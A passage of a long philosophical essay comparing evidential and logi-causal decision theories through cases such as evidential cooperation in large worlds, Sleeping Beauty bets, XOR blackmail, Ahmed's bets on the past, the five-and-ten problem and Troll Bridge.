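In *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar gives two reasons for doubting ordinary causal decision theory: it doesn't support ECL, and it defects against a twin. He considers the ECL objection weaker, because it has no force for anyone who doesn't find ECL appealing, and he can imagine rejecting ECL himself on reflection. But he thinks ECL matters more to humans in practice. A causal decision theorist can also commit in advance to cooperating with a twin, whereas we are "born into" whatever correlations we have with distant civilisations.

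### Unequal positions

All the civilisations in that example faced the same choice. Real agents have different resources and opportunities, and cooperation may suit some of them better than others.

Suppose Ann can give up $1 to get Bob $2, and Bob can give up $4 to get Ann $6. If both help, Ann gains $5 and Bob loses $2. Bob will refuse even if he is certain that Ann's choice matches his, whether he is an evidentialist or a logi-causalist.

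They could both do better on average by choosing a policy before they knew who would be Ann and who would be Bob. Suppose each has an equal chance of being either. A policy of helping in either position would then cost a player $2.50 on average, and the other player's help would be worth $4, so each would expect to gain $1.50 if both followed the policy. Two logi-causalists who run the same algorithm would adopt it. So would two evidentialists who are merely similar, as long as one player's adopting the policy raises the probability that the other does by more than 0.625 ($2.50/$4).

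This only works for updateless agents, because Bob has to keep to the policy after he finds out that he is Bob. Bob must also be able to make sense of the idea that he might have been Ann, and whether he can was already a problem for Kollin's proposal for agents with unequal computing power.

In ECL, an agent's position includes her values, so an agent who chooses as if she didn't know them needs some other way to rank outcomes. Oesterheld argues that everyone should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of the collaborators' utility functions. The participants then have to arrive at the same weights without talking to each other. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem with incomplete information, in which nobody is sure of the others' values or circumstances.

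Another question is which of Bob's options counts as doing the same as Ann. A decision to plant a forest is poor evidence about what happens on a planet without trees. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden recommends more abstract decisions, such as resolving to be more inclined to help other value systems whose supporters one is plausibly correlated with. The corresponding resolution for somebody else is fairly clear, and everyone gains if everyone keeps to it. He suspects that still more abstract policies would support cooperation in even more unequal situations.

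This seems a good answer for evidentialists. However, a very abstract resolution lets each agent decide how much help to give, and agents may favour themselves. The answer helps logi-causalists only if the agents reach their resolutions by running the same procedure, which is a little more likely for a simple resolution than for a whole decision theory.

### Disagreeing about the correlation

Both the voter and the distant civilisation need conditional probabilities, and two competent reasoners may have different ones. Martín Soto has argued that such differences could be permanent. Reasoners who disagree about a theorem can look for a proof, but if they disagree about what Bob would do if Alice made a commitment that she never in fact makes, they will never find out which of them was right.

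In one of his examples, Alice considers a commitment that she hopes will lead to cooperation. She studies Bob's source code, concludes that he would probably react badly, and drops the idea. Bob has worked out that he would have reciprocated, so he is surprised when she doesn't commit. They miss a deal that both wanted. Neither believes anything false about what actually happens, so neither has a reason to change how they think about such questions, and they could make the same mistake again.

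An evidentialist can safely make conditional bets because they are refunded when the condition is false, but the refund also means that she learns nothing from them in that case. A logical inductor's prices can become very accurate about which sentences are true while the inductor keeps misjudging a deal it never tries.

Alice could try the commitment occasionally to see what happens, but random experiments can upset cooperation that was already working. She could talk to Bob, but then each has to judge how the other's behaviour depends on what they say, which is the kind of question they disagree about. Soto prefers to compare the rules of thumb behind their judgements. If Alice's have done better than Bob's on mathematical questions that they can check, both have some reason to trust hers here. Better still, they could pool all their rules in a single logical inductor and run it on everything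 either of them has learned.

This is sensible, though it assumes that rules that work well on checkable questions also work well on uncheckable ones. Soto thinks that very capable reasoners would probably converge enough to cooperate. He estimates a roughly 20% chance that this problem would prevent superintelligent AI systems from cooperating if cooperation were their only goal.

Logi-causalists are no better off. They would disagree about the graph instead of the conditional probabilities, and the effects of interventions that nobody carries out are just as hard to check.

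### Counting the same evidence twice

An agent that treats the choices of many others as its own doing risks counting some of its evidence twice. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, this double counting led Beauty to accept odds of 4 to 1 on tails. She believes tails is twice as likely as heads because tails involves two wakings instead of one. This belief follows from the self-indication assumption, which many philosophers accept.

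If she is an evidentialist, she also counts a winning bet twice, because she knows she makes the same decision at both wakings. A logi-causalist does the same, because she runs the same algorithm at both wakings.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes a Dutch book that exploits this, which comes from the philosopher R. A. Briggs. With convenient numbers, the bookie offers Beauty one bet on Sunday, before the toss, and another every time she wakes:

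| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | Wins $17 | Loses $14 |
| Bets on waking | Loses $19 | Wins $6 twice |
| Total | Loses $2 | Loses $2 |

Sunday's bet is worth $1.50 to anyone who believes the coin is fair. When Beauty wakes, she calculates that the second bet is worth 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67, so she accepts that too. This calculation counts the second waking twice, once in the probabilities and once in the winnings. She would have refused the bet if she had counted it only once, because the bet is worth −$3.50 with even odds on the coin, and about −$2.33 if she counts only the winnings from her present waking.

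The same problem arises without repeated awakenings. Paul Christiano imagines having 50% credence in a mathematical statement and checking it on a calculator that is wrong 1% of the time. The calculator reports that the statement is true, so odds of 99 to 1 seem right. But suppose the universe contains many copies of him, each with a calculator, and he cares equally about all their winnings. If the statement is true, 99% of the copies see the same answer and bet as he does, compared with only 1% if it is false. Having already raised his credence to 99%, he multiplies the odds by 99 again to account for the copies and accepts odds of 9,801 to 1.

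One remedy is to stop updating on observations and rely only on the number of correlated bettors. Hebbar reluctantly adopts this ban on updating. A case of Conitzer's shows that the ban has to be very strict. Two Beauties share a bank account. One can wake only in a white room and the other only in a black room. There is a 1/4 chance that only the white room exists, a 1/4 chance that only the black room exists, and a 1/2 chance that both do.

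Even the most cautious kind of updating can lead to double counting. A Beauty who finds herself in the white room merely rules out the possibility that it doesn't exist, which raises her credence that both rooms exist to 2/3. If she assumes that the other Beauty would bet as she does, she accepts odds of 4 to 1 that both exist, whereas she would have accepted only 2 to 1 if she had planned her bet in advance.

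DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that evidentialists should keep updating and accept the strange bets. If Beauty can commit on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet and lose nothing. If she can't, she has reason when she wakes to think that tails is likely and that her choice decides two bets, and he sees no mistake in acting on both beliefs. He also finds it odd that what she believes about a coin should depend on her decision theory, or on whether she cares about others in her position.

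His last point is persuasive, but his defence weakens the evidentialist's case elsewhere. A causal decision theorist who buys one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes can also reply that he would have committed himself on Monday if he could, and that on Tuesday the purchase looked good by his own standards. The evidentialist can point out that Beauty's situation changes when she wakes, whereas the buyer's doesn't change between Monday and Tuesday. But to use the same answer against Demski's bookie, the evidentialist must first decide which changes are important enough to excuse a guaranteed loss.

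None of this favors either logi-causalism or evidentialism. Updateless versions of both views avoid double counting because their formulas use the agent's prior probabilities, but versions of either view that update on observations can double count.

### Three copies and a button

Ordinary causal decision theory has no trouble with Beauty's bets, because it counts only the bet she is making now. Hebbar says this is a good reason to want to adopt the theory. He doesn't adopt it, partly because of the best-of-three problem, the earlier case of the green button. In that case, a causal decision theorist won't pay $1 to press the button, even though his three identical copies would earn $1,000 if at least two of them pressed.

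He does not press because he is certain that the other two copies do the same thing. If he thought there was more than a 1-in-1,000 chance that exactly one of them would press, he would press as well.

In a variant, pressing costs nothing in itself, but the agent loses $1 if exactly one copy presses, which can't happen because the copies are identical. The causal decision theorist reasons that pressing makes no difference if the other two press and loses him $1 if they don't. He therefore doesn't press, and ends up $1,000 worse off to avoid an impossible penalty. Hebbar admits that functional decision theory also involves considering impossible situations, but thinks it does so in a more reasonable way.

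Some readers replied that causal decision theory could handle the problem if each copy had its own coin to toss, though the agent in Hebbar's problem has none. In their version, with a prize of $5, the best plan is for every copy to press with a probability of about 0.887. If the other two follow this plan, a copy gains nothing by departing from it, so a causal decision theorist can follow it too. But if the other two never press, he has no reason to press either, so his theory permits the good outcome without recommending it.

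The results change if the three agents are merely similar. Suppose they independently approximate the same ideal theory, as in the two-player game, each with 80% accuracy. There is then a 32% chance that exactly one of the other two presses. Pressing is therefore worth about $319 to a causal decision theorist or a logi-causalist, and more to an evidentialist, so all three kinds of agent press.

The logi-causalist faces a problem as the agents become more alike. At an accuracy of 99.99%, the chance that exactly one of the others presses is about 1 in 5,000, which is too small to be worth a dollar. If she gives each approximation its own node, she refuses to press, as the causal decision theorist does, and presses again only when the three algorithms are identical. She can avoid this by assigning a probability of about one in a thousand or more to the algorithms already being identical. The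 evidentialist presses at every level of accuracy.

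## Actions that are only evidence for a logical fact

Evidentialists cooperate with similar agents because they act on correlations that logi-causalists ignore. Logi-causalists reply that acting on these correlations can lead an agent to give something up for good news about things she doesn't affect.

### What smoking tells the smoker

The traditional example is the smoking lesion, described earlier, which causes both cancer and a love of smoking. If 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, then with the earlier figures, about 79% of smokers and 21% of non-smokers get cancer.

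An agent who treats her own choice like a choice by a random member of the population values smoking at $207,000 and abstaining at $794,000, so she abstains. An agent who intervenes on her choice holds fixed her chance of having the lesion, so she values smoking $1,000 more than abstaining.

However, the population figures may not apply to somebody who is deliberating, depending on how the lesion works. If the lesion produces a craving, the agent can notice the craving, and according to the tickle defence her choice then gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion. If the lesion makes her hand reach for a cigarette whatever she decides, smoking isn't a choice.

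An evidentialist who regards herself as an algorithm can also reply by conditioning on the statement "my algorithm outputs 'smoke' on this input". If people with and without the lesion run that algorithm on the same input, the statement is true of both groups or of neither, so supposing it doesn't tell her which group she is in. The lesion can create a correlation only by changing the algorithm or its input, for example by causing a craving, and she already knows whether she has a craving.

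This reply assumes that she knows where her algorithm ends. If she identifies with her whole brain, including the lesion, then "my algorithm outputs 'smoke'" may be good evidence that she has the lesion. In *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar says he doesn't know whether an agent with reasonable beliefs could ever face the problem, whether an evidentialist would smoke, or whether evidentialism is precise enough to give an answer. The answer may depend on which part of her algorithm the agent identifies with and how much of it she knows.

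Demski thinks evidential and causal agents disagree less often than people suppose, which also counts against using the smoking lesion as a test. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, Kollin instead identifies Troll Bridge as the problem where the updateless versions of the two theories disagree. Kollin calls it a logical version of the smoking lesion, but is unsure what lesson to draw from it.

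Supporters of functional decision theory also ask for more detail when critics offer a lesion case as a counterexample. In Murder Lesion, a lesion makes people more likely both to shoot at a rival and to miss. Levinstein and Soares argue that the theory gives the right verdict once the case is correctly spelled out. It would be odd to accept this reply from them but not from evidentialists.

### A letter from a predictor

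XOR blackmail makes the correlation much harder to explain away. A trustworthy predictor knows whether the agent will die soon and how she would respond to a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true (the logical relation "XOR"): she will die soon, or she will burn $10 after reading it. The agent receives the letter, which explains this rule.

Suppose that before the letter came, she had a 1% chance of dying soon, and that she counts death as a loss of $1,000,000. An evidentialist who updates on the letter reasons that if she burns the money, she isn't about to die and loses only $10, but if she keeps it, she is about to die. She therefore burns it, even though burning it has no effect on her health.

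Comparing policies instead gives a different answer:

| Policy | Would die soon anyway (1%) | Would not die soon (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn $10 on getting the letter | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $10 | $10,009.90 |
| Keep the money | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Her policy affects when she gets the letter, but not whether she dies. An updateless evidentialist compares the average outcome of each policy and keeps the money. A logi-causalist who forgets facts downstream of her output also keeps the money. She forgets the letter, because the predictor used her output to decide whether to send it. The letter is therefore a problem for evidentialists who update on what they observe, and for logi-causalists who intervene on their output without forgetting the letter.

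### A proof instead of a letter

Hebbar gives a version of the problem without the letter. Very early in life, before she has heard of updatelessness, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. She also finds that burning the money isn't upstream of dying.

Conditioning works as before. If she burns the money, the proof implies that she will live, and if she doesn't, it implies that she will die. Burning costs $10 and keeping the money costs $1,000,000, so an evidentialist burns it.

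To intervene, the agent needs to use the same probability of dying for both options. Suppose she thinks she has a 30% chance of burning the money. By the proof, she must then think she has a 70% chance of dying. She expects to lose $700,010 if she burns the money and $700,000 if she keeps it, so she keeps it.

Her calculation includes a 70% chance that she burns the money and dies, an outcome she has proved impossible. As she becomes surer that she will keep the money, she also becomes surer that she will die. Hebbar himself complains that ordinary causal decision theory advises against pressing a button because of a logically impossible penalty, and an evidentialist can make a similar complaint about her calculation.

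As mentioned earlier, Hebbar says that an agent whose do-operator forgets downstream facts without cutting any arrows burns the money, while one whose do-operator does both keeps it. He doesn't derive this, but it follows if the proof reflects some upstream fact that determines both whether she burns the money and whether she dies. Forgetting leaves upstream facts in place, so only cutting removes the correlation. With the letter it is the other way round, because the correlation depends on remembering something downstream:

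| Operator | With the letter | With the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Only conditions | Burns | Burns |
| Cuts, then conditions | Burns | Keeps |
| Forgets, then conditions | Keeps | Burns |
| Cuts and forgets, then conditions | Keeps | Keeps |

The last column depends on how the agent draws the graph. She might instead place "exactly one of these is true" downstream of both burning and dying, as in some of the graphs for the digits of π and *e*. She would then forget what she had proved, and an agent who forgets without cutting would keep the money. It is hard to say which graph is right because nobody has fully defined logical direction.

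### Whether to burn the money

One response is to deny that anyone could be in this position. In the versions of both theories that Hebbar considers, the agent must not update on observations, to avoid double counting, so she can't learn the fact from a letter and has to deduce it. Hebbar finds it hard to imagine how she could do that if burning the money had no logical influence on dying.

If she can prove separately that she will die soon and that she won't burn $10, she has also proved that exactly one of the two events, dying soon or burning $10, will happen. But then she gives burning the money a probability of zero, and the evidential formula is undefined. Such a proof therefore doesn't show that an evidentialist would burn the money. To show that, a proof would have to link the two events while leaving both of them open.

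Hebbar adds that some people will want an answer even if the case turns out to be impossible, because they think what makes a decision correct shouldn't depend on whether a conceivable situation can occur. This is reasonable when the missing details don't matter, but they matter here because the two graphs describe different possible links between the burning and the dying, and the agent's choice can depend on which graph she uses.

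An agent with strong evidential intuitions may accept the case and burn the money. She can point out that her proof leaves only two possible futures, one in which she lives with $10 less and one in which she dies. She can't both keep the money and live, so it is misleading to say that she wasted $10.

An agent can also refuse to burn the money because, before she found the proof, she would have wanted to commit to refusing. Suppose she thought at that time that her response to such a proof had nothing to do with her health, and that she would find the proof exactly when its conclusion was true. The table for the letter then applies, with the proof in place of the letter, and keeping the money saves $9.90 on average. But if she already suspected that people who burn money in this situation tend to live, she might have preferred to commit to burning it. So the commitment has to date from before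 she noticed the connection.

Hebbar sets the case in early life to challenge this answer. When the agent really was ignorant, she hadn't yet adopted updatelessness, so she has to honour a commitment she never made and only would have wanted to make. He mentions the possible reply that an agent's state of knowledge is very small and excludes her memories. She could then claim to have been ignorant when she adopted updatelessness. He suspects this view would cause trouble elsewhere.

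The logi-causalist still answers that burning the money doesn't cause survival. However, the case stipulates that she has found that burning isn't upstream of dying, and nobody yet knows how to establish facts of this kind in general.

### Ahmed's bet on the past

Ahmed's betting cases support the opposite accusation. In these cases, an agent who considers only what she brings about seems to lose money, while an agent who treats her choice as evidence profits.

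In the best known of these cases, Bob has a proposition P written on a slip of paper, and Alice must choose between two bets on it:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. Bob then tells her that P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

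Alice is confident that the world is deterministic. If she takes Bet 2, the past must have caused her to take it, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. An evidentialist takes Bet 2. A causal decision theorist reasons that she can't control the past and that Bet 1 is better whatever the past was like, so she takes Bet 1.

*Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a blog post by Schwarz on Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, gives a version without betting. An agent likes raising her hand, but she wants much more for the state of the world 10,000 years ago, together with the laws of nature, to entail that she will lower it. Schwarz considers such cases a powerful challenge to causal decision theory.

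Ahmed rejects the picture of a decision as a fork in a road. He thinks that if determinism is true, Alice should see herself as choosing between roads that were always separate, one where P was always true and one where it was always false. This resembles Taylor's view that a robot that chose differently would have had different code, except that on Ahmed's view the whole past would differ.

The philosopher Adam Elga extends the challenge in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* to all "suppositional" theories, which are roughly those that evaluate an option by what holds supposing the agent takes it. These include ordinary causal decision theory. Elga argues that no agent who follows such a theory can both bet sensibly on deterministic laws they are confident are true and take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem whose payoffs depend on those laws.

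Logi-causalists can escape Elga's dilemma by refusing to take both boxes. Levinstein and Soares are willing to recommend an option that is worse than an alternative by causal standards, as they do in the Death on Olympus case.

A logi-causalist can also take Bet 2 from Bob. The past made Alice an agent who runs a certain algorithm, but whether that caused her to take Bet 2 depends on what the algorithm outputs. She can therefore treat P as an effect of the output, even though the events P describes happened long ago.

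### Betting on what the axioms prove

Kollin adapted the bet to logic to block this escape. The payoffs are the same, but P is now the proposition that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, proves that the agent takes Bet 2.

If her algorithm stops and outputs "Bet 2", Peano arithmetic can prove that it does by following the calculation step by step. If the algorithm outputs "Bet 1", Peano arithmetic won't prove that it outputs "Bet 2", provided that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. The agent therefore wins $1 with Bet 2 and loses $1 with Bet 1, as Alice does.

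An agent who holds P fixed sees it differently. Suppose she gives P a probability of 0.4:

| How the agent evaluates the bets | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on her output | −$1 | $1 | Bet 2 |
| Intervenes, with P outside her control | $3.40 | −$5.60 | Bet 1 |
| Intervenes, with P downstream of her output | −$1 | $1 | Bet 2 |

Everyone agrees about the first row. Kollin thinks functional decision theory belongs in the second row. Causal decision theory treats the past and the laws of nature as beyond the agent's control. Functional decision theory has the same structure, so it should presumably treat the axioms of arithmetic the same way, and Kollin suggests that nothing is further upstream than the axioms.

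The LessWrong user gjm disagreed about which outcomes to compare. An agent that plans to take Bet 2 expects to win $1. If its algorithm output "Bet 1" instead, gjm argued, Peano arithmetic would no longer prove that the agent takes Bet 2, so the agent would lose $1. Kollin replied that switching to Bet 1 is excellent evidence that P is false, but that functional decision theory isn't supposed to reason from evidence.

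Another user, Zane, distinguished the axioms from what they prove. The axioms are upstream of the agent's choice, but what they prove about a particular function depends on what that function is. This seems to be the right answer to Kollin's version. P isn't one of the axioms, and proving it involves working through the agent's own algorithm. P is therefore downstream of the agent's output, for much the same reason that a prediction made by running the agent's code is.

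Another commenter doubted that a single rule could settle all such questions, because which mathematical statements count as upstream depends on what we imagine changing and what we imagine responding. Kollin objected that functional decision theory would then be uninteresting, because one could get any recommendation out of it. The commenter answered that a theory can rely on common sense without permitting every answer, and that a finished version would include standards for constructing the right counterfactual in each case.

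Common sense seems good enough for this bet because P is explicitly about the agent's output, but it is less helpful when P doesn't mention the agent. Suppose P is "the trillion-trillionth decimal digit of π is even", and the agent has somehow proved that she takes Bet 2 if and only if P is true. She doesn't know the digit and hasn't decided how to bet.

An evidentialist takes Bet 2 again and wins $1. A logi-causalist can't say that her choice affects the digit, so she gives P a probability of 1/2 whichever bet she takes. She values Bet 1 at $4.50 and Bet 2 at −$4.50, and takes Bet 1. By her own proof, this means the digit is odd and she will lose $1.

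This has the same structure as logical XOR blackmail. Keeping the $10 is better whether or not the agent is going to die, just as Bet 1 is better whether or not the digit is even. In both cases, the agent has a proof that rules out the best and the worst of the four outcomes. An agent who only conditions on her choice burns the money and takes Bet 2, while one who cuts the arrows into her choice keeps the money and takes Bet 1.

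Some people will want to keep the money and also take Bet 2, but neither method allows both if the two graphs have the same shape. The intuitions may differ because we think of death as happening in the body, whatever the agent has proved, whereas a digit of π matters to her only through the bet. Neither formula represents that difference. A logi-causalist might dismiss the bet on the digit because nobody could find such a proof without already knowing the digit or the choice. She may well be right, but the same doubt applies to the proof in logical XOR blackmail, so she would also have to stop using that case against evidentialists.

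## Conditioning on an action the agent will not take: five-and-ten and Troll Bridge

If an agent is certain it won't take action A, it can't use conditioning to work out whether outcome B would follow from A, because the ratio formula, P(A and B)/P(A), gives 0/0.

An agent that is still deliberating usually isn't certain what it will do, but one that can reason about its own code may become certain too early and choose badly as a result. The usual ways of preventing this lead to Troll Bridge, the main argument against evaluating actions by conditioning on them.

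### Five and ten

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Nobody is predicting its choice. The agent is a program that knows its own code and reasons by searching for proofs in Peano arithmetic, or PA. In a stripped-down version, it searches for a proof of this statement:

```
S:  If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing.
```

If it finds a proof, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. The program seems harmless, because S looks false and PA shouldn't prove it.

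However, each "if" in S is plain logical implication, so the second half of S is true whenever the agent doesn't take the $10. Suppose PA did prove S. The agent would find the proof and take the $5, which would make the first half true. It wouldn't take the $10, so the second half would be true as well. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true, and Löb's theorem then shows that S is provable.

### Löb's theorem

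PA can express statements about its own proofs, because we can code proofs as numbers. But it proves "if PA proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it proves anyway. This is Löb's theorem, which lets two FairBots cooperate.

Suppose that PA does prove this for some P. Then PA must also prove P. To see why, let L be the self-referential statement "if L is provable, then P is true". Suppose that L is provable. The proof can be checked in PA, so PA also proves that L is provable. From these two results, PA proves P. We assumed that if P is provable, then P is true, so P is true. This shows that if L is provable, then P is true, which is the statement L itself. We have therefore proved L, so L is provable, and P follows.

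If P is "0 = 1", then "if PA proves P, then P is true" means that PA doesn't prove 0 = 1, i.e. that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it proves 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and a commenter on *Pitfalls with Proofs* suspected that the theorem was closely linked to Troll Bridge.

In the five-and-ten problem, PA can prove from the agent's code that if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S, and the agent takes the $5. S is true, since the agent gets $5 and the statement about the $10 is vacuously true because the agent never takes the $10. The agent goes wrong by using this vacuous truth as a reason not to take the $10.

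Löb's theorem in its usual form covers proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) introduced a version for reasoners with limited memory and speed, so limiting the search does not reliably avoid the problem.

### Acting against one's own proofs

One remedy is the "chicken rule". The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. If PA is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof, because taking the action would make the proved statement false. The agent therefore can't prove in advance what it will do.

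This blocks the proof of S. Even if S were provable, PA could no longer prove that the agent takes the $5, because the agent might have found a proof that it won't take the $10 and taken the $10 for that reason. It would then get $10, and S would be false. PA can't rule this out without proving its own consistency.

An agent that uses probabilities can follow a similar rule by taking any action to which it assigns probability zero. If its beliefs are consistent, the ratio formula is then always defined. Demski's post *Troll Bridge* compares this rule with two others. The agent could take any action whose probability falls below a small threshold, since it probably has little experience of actions it rarely takes, or it could explore by choosing at random a small fraction of the time. Demski regards all these rules as closely related because each stops the agent from being too sure of what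 it will do.

Exploration costs little in the five-and-ten problem. If the agent decides by coin toss in 1% of rounds, it takes the $5 in half of those and loses 2.5 cents a round on average. But an agent that tries everything will eventually try something disastrous. It also learns only what happens when it acts at random, which may differ from what happens when it acts deliberately.

The chicken rule seems to have no drawback by comparison, since a consistent agent never has to act on it. However, the agent can't prove that it is consistent. When it reasons about its own behaviour, it therefore has to allow for the possibility that the rule has made it act, and Troll Bridge is built around that possibility.

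### The troll's bridge

Eisenstat discovered the problem, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents an earlier, more abstract form of it. In that version, an agent can take a safe 5 or choose an action that pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The troll was added later to make the problem easier to understand.

In Demski's version, an agent wants to cross a stream. Crossing by the bridge is worth +10, and not using it is worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll under the bridge will blow it up, which is worth −10 to the agent. In the purely logical version, this means that the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Few mathematicians doubt that PA is consistent, so the bridge is almost certainly safe.

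The agent looks for proofs of what each action would pay and picks the action with the best payoff it can prove. To keep the argument short, suppose that it crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing pays +10, and otherwise stays. Let B be the statement "if I cross, I get −10". Working in PA, the agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I cross.
2. Suppose also that PA proves B.
3. Given my code, I cross only if PA proves that crossing pays +10.
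4. PA can follow my code, so it also proves that I cross. It therefore proves that I get both −10 and +10, so PA is inconsistent.
5. So the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
6. Lines 1 to 5 show that if PA proves B, then B is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

The agent is now certain that crossing would blow up the bridge, so it does not cross. As in the five-and-ten problem, B is true because the agent never crosses.

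Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, when it should arguably be unsure. The agent also reasons as though it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing a bridge. He doesn't object to its decision to stay, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that PA is consistent and so can't cross a bridge whose safety depends on that.

One reader replied that the argument depends on the details of the agent's code, such as what it does when it finds no useful proof. Demski answered that we can adjust the troll to suit the agent. He also found it worrying that such a small detail could decide whether the agent reasons sensibly.

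### An agent that can weigh the risk

The problem is more serious for an agent that uses probabilities, because such an agent doesn't need a proof that the bridge is safe. Demski considers an evidentialist agent that gives probability zero to anything it can refute. It crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, stays if it gives staying a probability of zero, and otherwise picks the action with the higher conditional expected utility, staying in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

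Suppose again that the agent crosses and that B is provable. The agent respects proofs, so it values crossing at −10 and staying at 0. Since crossing looked worse than staying, the chicken rule must have made the agent cross. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, so B is true. By Löb's theorem, B is provable, so the agent stays.

In the five-and-ten problem, the chicken rule blocked the unwanted proof because an agent that acted on the rule would get $10, contrary to S. In Troll Bridge, the troll's response means that an agent that acts on the rule gets −10, consistent with B, so this case completes the proof instead of blocking it.

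The evidentialist agent refuses to cross because it is certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses. If it gave the explosion a probability of one in a million instead, it would value crossing at 9.99998. Demski points out that the argument works even if the explosion has a utility of −0.000001. With that payoff, an agent weighing the risk should cross unless the chance that the bridge is safe is below about one in ten million.

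An agent that doesn't know every logical truth still fails if it accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. According to Demski, a logical inductor that explores and chooses by conditional expectations would also fail. It might cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing. He leaves out the details of this case, so it has less support than the others.

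For an agent that explores, the troll also has to blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. Such a troll can fool a simple learning agent that never reasons about proofs into not crossing, since the bridge blows up every time it experiments with crossing. But the same agent will cross if it initially expects the bridge to be safe. Demski doesn't count this as a real Troll Bridge, because the result depends on the agent's initial beliefs. He also doesn't count a troll that punishes everyone who crosses, whatever their reasons, because the agent then couldn't have done any better.

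### Is the agent's reasoning bad?

Some readers defended the agent. One gave a sensible-sounding version of its reasoning: if the agent crossed, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, and so proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the agent had better not cross. Another reader pointed out that anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it start to cross should expect an explosion. But he thought that an observer's inference from the crossing is a poor guide for the agent while it is still deciding.

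Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees that moving her queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she doesn't make the move. After a long exchange, Demski conceded that it can be reasonable to expect further mistakes after a move if there was already reason to think the move was bad. He still objected to circular reasoning, in which the move looks bad only because the player expects mistakes to follow, and she expects those mistakes only because the move looks bad.

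He concluded that the proof-based agent might be reasoning sensibly, since it never takes a risk it can't prove safe and so has an independent reason not to cross. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it could have treated the explosion as a small risk. It is persuaded otherwise only by a proof that depends on its being persuaded. This seems right, and it makes the probabilistic version a much better objection to evidentialism.

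Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". The hidden fault here is inconsistency, which would make the agent more likely to cross and would also cause the explosion, much as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Demski has often defended evidentialists against the smoking lesion, but says his defences don't work here. The tickle defence, for example, presumably fails because an agent has no craving that would tell it whether its logic is consistent.

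One reader suggested helping an evidentialist agent avoid the proof by giving it an extra option, "stop thinking about this", which it could choose when further thought seemed harmful. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its beliefs had become reliable. If it wrongly judged a line of thought harmful, it would also have no way to correct the mistake.

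The reader then suggested that the agent could find the proof and afterwards return to its earlier beliefs. Demski's counterexample is a predictor who rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent has at some point realised that she does this. An agent that realises this and then forgets it will act as it otherwise would have, and get punished. Demski thinks an agent that could reliably tell when to ignore its own reasoning would already have solved another open problem, how to be updateless about logical facts.

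### How counterfactuals get across

The Troll Bridge argument fails at line 3, or at the matching step for the probabilistic agent, if the agent's counterfactuals are independent of its conditional beliefs. That step uses the agent's code to show that it would cross only for a bad reason. But a proof of B needn't change what this agent thinks would happen if it crossed. It may cross because its counterfactual expectation is +10, and the troll doesn't punish that. So the provability of B no longer implies B, Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and the agent crosses safely.

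In a logi-causalist's graph, PA's consistency isn't downstream of her output, so intervening on the output doesn't change it. If she assigns a probability of one in a million to PA being inconsistent, she values crossing at 9.99998 and crosses.

Evidentialists can't answer Troll Bridge as easily as XOR blackmail, where an updateless evidentialist keeps her money. Even the updateless versions of the two views disagree about Troll Bridge, and according to *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, UCDT is thought to give the correct answer. The evidentialist also can't say that she expects to do better on average, because the bridge is safe and she gives up 10 every time by not crossing.

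But it doesn't show that logical facts cause one another. Eisenstat used Troll Bridge to argue for counterfactuals of any kind, and his subjective theory, which uses no graph, also lets an agent cross. Some accounts of logical counterfactuals fail on the bridge too. The abstract version of the problem was a counterexample to a conjecture in which Garrabrant tried to identify logical counterfactuals by the lengths of proofs. A critic of Demski's granted that some logical graph gives the intuitively right answer, but asked how anyone would find that graph formally.

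Kollin gives no reasons for being unsure what the case teaches, but there are some. Whether a reason is dumb depends on the theory under attack, and Demski says that the troll's standard should be one that the theory's own supporters accept. He reports that some supporters of proof-based decision theory reject the troll's standard, because they think it makes perfect sense for the agent to treat the consistency of PA as under its control. Demski also allows that the problem may be too hard, and that we may have to accept agents' vulnerability to this kind of reasoning. But that would be an uncomfortable position for an evidentialist who criticises causal decision theorists for losing money to a bookie.

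### Equal in fact but not in the hypothetical

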